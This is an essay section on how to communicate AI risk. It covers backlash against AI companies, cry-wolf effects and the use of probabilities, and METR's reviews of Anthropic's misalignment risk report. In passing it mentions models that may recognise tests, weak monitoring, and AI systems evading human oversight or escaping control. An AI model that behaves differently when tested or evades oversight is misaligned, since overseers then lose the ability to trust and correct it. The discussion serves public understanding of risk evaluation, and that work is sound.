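On 10 April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, in the New Republic, reports that the suspect had written a manifesto warning of the existential threat from AI and advocating killing the heads of AI companies. A week later, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had called some of the talk about AI irresponsible. Lehane told the *San Francisco Standard* that spreading such ideas has consequences.

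Lehane criticised two extremes. One group promises lives of leisure in beachside homes, and the other, whom he called "doomers", has a very dark view of humanity. He proposed that companies explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

Lehane claims that warnings made the public hostile to AI and that they encouraged violence. These claims need different evidence. On hostility, Angelo cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. But Angelo attributes the backlash to warnings about jobs, higher electricity bills and dangers to children, not mainly to talk of extinction. Some of the job warnings came from AI executives, including Amodei. This fits the message tests, where people said that jobs and children would move them more than extinction. However, a poll taken at one time cannot show what caused the answers. The American experiment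 with a mock article about AI's risks also shows that negative messages can lower support for AI, at least briefly.

Experiments can't settle the claim about violence, because they measure average effects on a few thousand people, and a message that harmlessly worries almost everyone could still contribute to one attack. If a post reached 100 million people and one in 10 million responded violently (an invented rate), there would be ten attackers, far too few for any survey to detect. We also can't tell from one manifesto whether the suspect would have been peaceful without the warnings. Angelo describes another attack, in a dispute about local development, in which someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres.

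Others blamed the companies' promises or their conduct. A month before the attack, Maney (2026) argued in a commentary that Altman and other executives had created the hostility by overhyping their technology. In August, Amodei denied that leaders' warnings were the main cause of the hostility, which he called a crisis of trust. He argued that a cheerful marketing campaign would not help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman's view was closer to Lehane's. He said that the industry had explained AI's benefits badly (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'*, 2026).

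The mock article about AI's benefits made Americans more favourable to AI, which is some evidence for explaining those benefits. But the article looked like ordinary news, and a company's advertisement might not work as well. Lehane himself later looked beyond messaging, warning in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they shared the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil revenue with residents.

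Lehane also complained about extreme predictions that "haven't come to fruition". This is the worry that false alarms will discredit later warnings. Angelo partly agrees, citing an unemployment rate of 4.3% and a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. But Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, so in April 2026 it was too early to call his prediction a false alarm.

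LeClerc found only a small cry-wolf effect, but students in that game also saw many warnings come true. Every warning of human extinction, however, will look false for as long as anyone is alive to judge it, as will a warning that persuades governments to prevent the disaster.

Stating a probability limits the damage. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and the other gives 1%. If the decade passes safely, the listener's confidence in the more worried forecaster should fall only slightly:

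(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 48%

If that forecaster had said 95%, confidence would fall to about 5%. A lower forecast protects the forecaster from this loss, but ten safe years then provide almost no evidence of who was right. Forecasters could make their views easier to check by also predicting whether earlier events will happen, such as AI systems evading human oversight in tests by a given year.

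A conditional warning such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" has no deadline, and nobody can disprove it until the condition is met. But people who forget the condition may still think the prediction has failed each time a new AI model is released and everyone survives.

### METR's judgement on Anthropic's models

A public judgement in October 2026 is an example of graded framing for a risk with no past frequencies. The risk was misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The main claims use graded words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and the listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

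*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Non-public examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

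The reason is as useful as the verdict, because readers can use it to judge when the verdict will stop applying. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may rise as they improve. The word "safe" would have conveyed none of this. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, kept both halves of the judgement in a heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". But the heading leaves out the reason, so someone who read only the heading could think the low risk was permanent.

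Jurkovic and colleagues also explained that their review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the conclusions did not change before publication. The judgement is still imprecise, because "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Either finding alone would mislead a reader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports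 that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. The vaccine experiments offer modest support for this, since explaining why a finding was uncertain did not appear to harm trust. They did not test how trust is affected when a speaker admits that the best evidence is secret.

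### Two messages rewritten

A graded message about AI should give a probability or range, the conditions it depends on, who disagrees, what people can do, and what would change the estimate. Take the doom sentence "Superhuman AI will kill us all." A speaker who believes this could say:

> "If a company builds AI far more capable than people in the next ten years, using today's training methods, I think there is a 90% to 99% chance that it will kill everyone. Many researchers disagree. In a 2023 survey, half of the researchers surveyed put a similar risk at 5% or less. Governments can prevent this by agreeing to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train AI. I would lower my estimate if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its inner workings and correct them."

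The rewritten message is just as alarming as the original. Replacing 90% with 10% would make it milder but would also attribute a different belief to the speaker. Hubinger could use the same structure with his own figure.

The utopian sentence "AI will cure all diseases and make everyone rich" makes two promises, so each needs its own estimate:

> "If AI keeps improving and hospitals can test new drugs faster, I think there is a 50% to 80% chance that within 20 years we will have good treatments for most diseases that are incurable today. I see only a 30% to 60% chance that most people will be much richer, because that also depends on how governments share the gains. Some experts expect slower change, and others fear that AI this capable would escape human control. Governments can help by paying for drug trials and requiring safety tests. I would lower my estimate for medicine if drugs designed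 with AI kept failing in trials as often as other drugs."

Apart from the survey result, the figures in both messages are invented. Experiments support some of the five elements much better than others.

| Element | Experimental support | What researchers have not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Probability or range | Fairly good: ranges rarely reduce source trust and usually do less damage than vague caveats | Personal probabilities with no data behind them |
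| Conditions | None | Whether people remember them |
| Who disagrees | None for a benefit, and some evidence of very small harm | Disagreement as wide as that over AI |
| What can be done | Good for attitudes and action: fear appeals worked better with efficacy information | Remedies as remote as an international treaty |
| What would change the estimate | Indirect: credibility fell less after a change in advice if people had read that such changes are normal | Naming the decisive evidence in advance |

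Messages about advanced AI should include the conditions a risk depends on and the disagreement about it, because omitting them would mislead people, although no experiment shows that including them helps. Telling people what they can do has the best evidence, yet warnings about AI often omit this or leave it vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for not saying what people are supposed to do.

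The rewritten messages are also about ten times as long as the originals. Many readers will skip part of them, and journalists will quote one sentence. A speaker with room for only one sentence could keep the condition, the probability and the remedy: "If companies build superhuman AI with today's methods, I think it will almost certainly kill everyone, so governments should agree to stop them."
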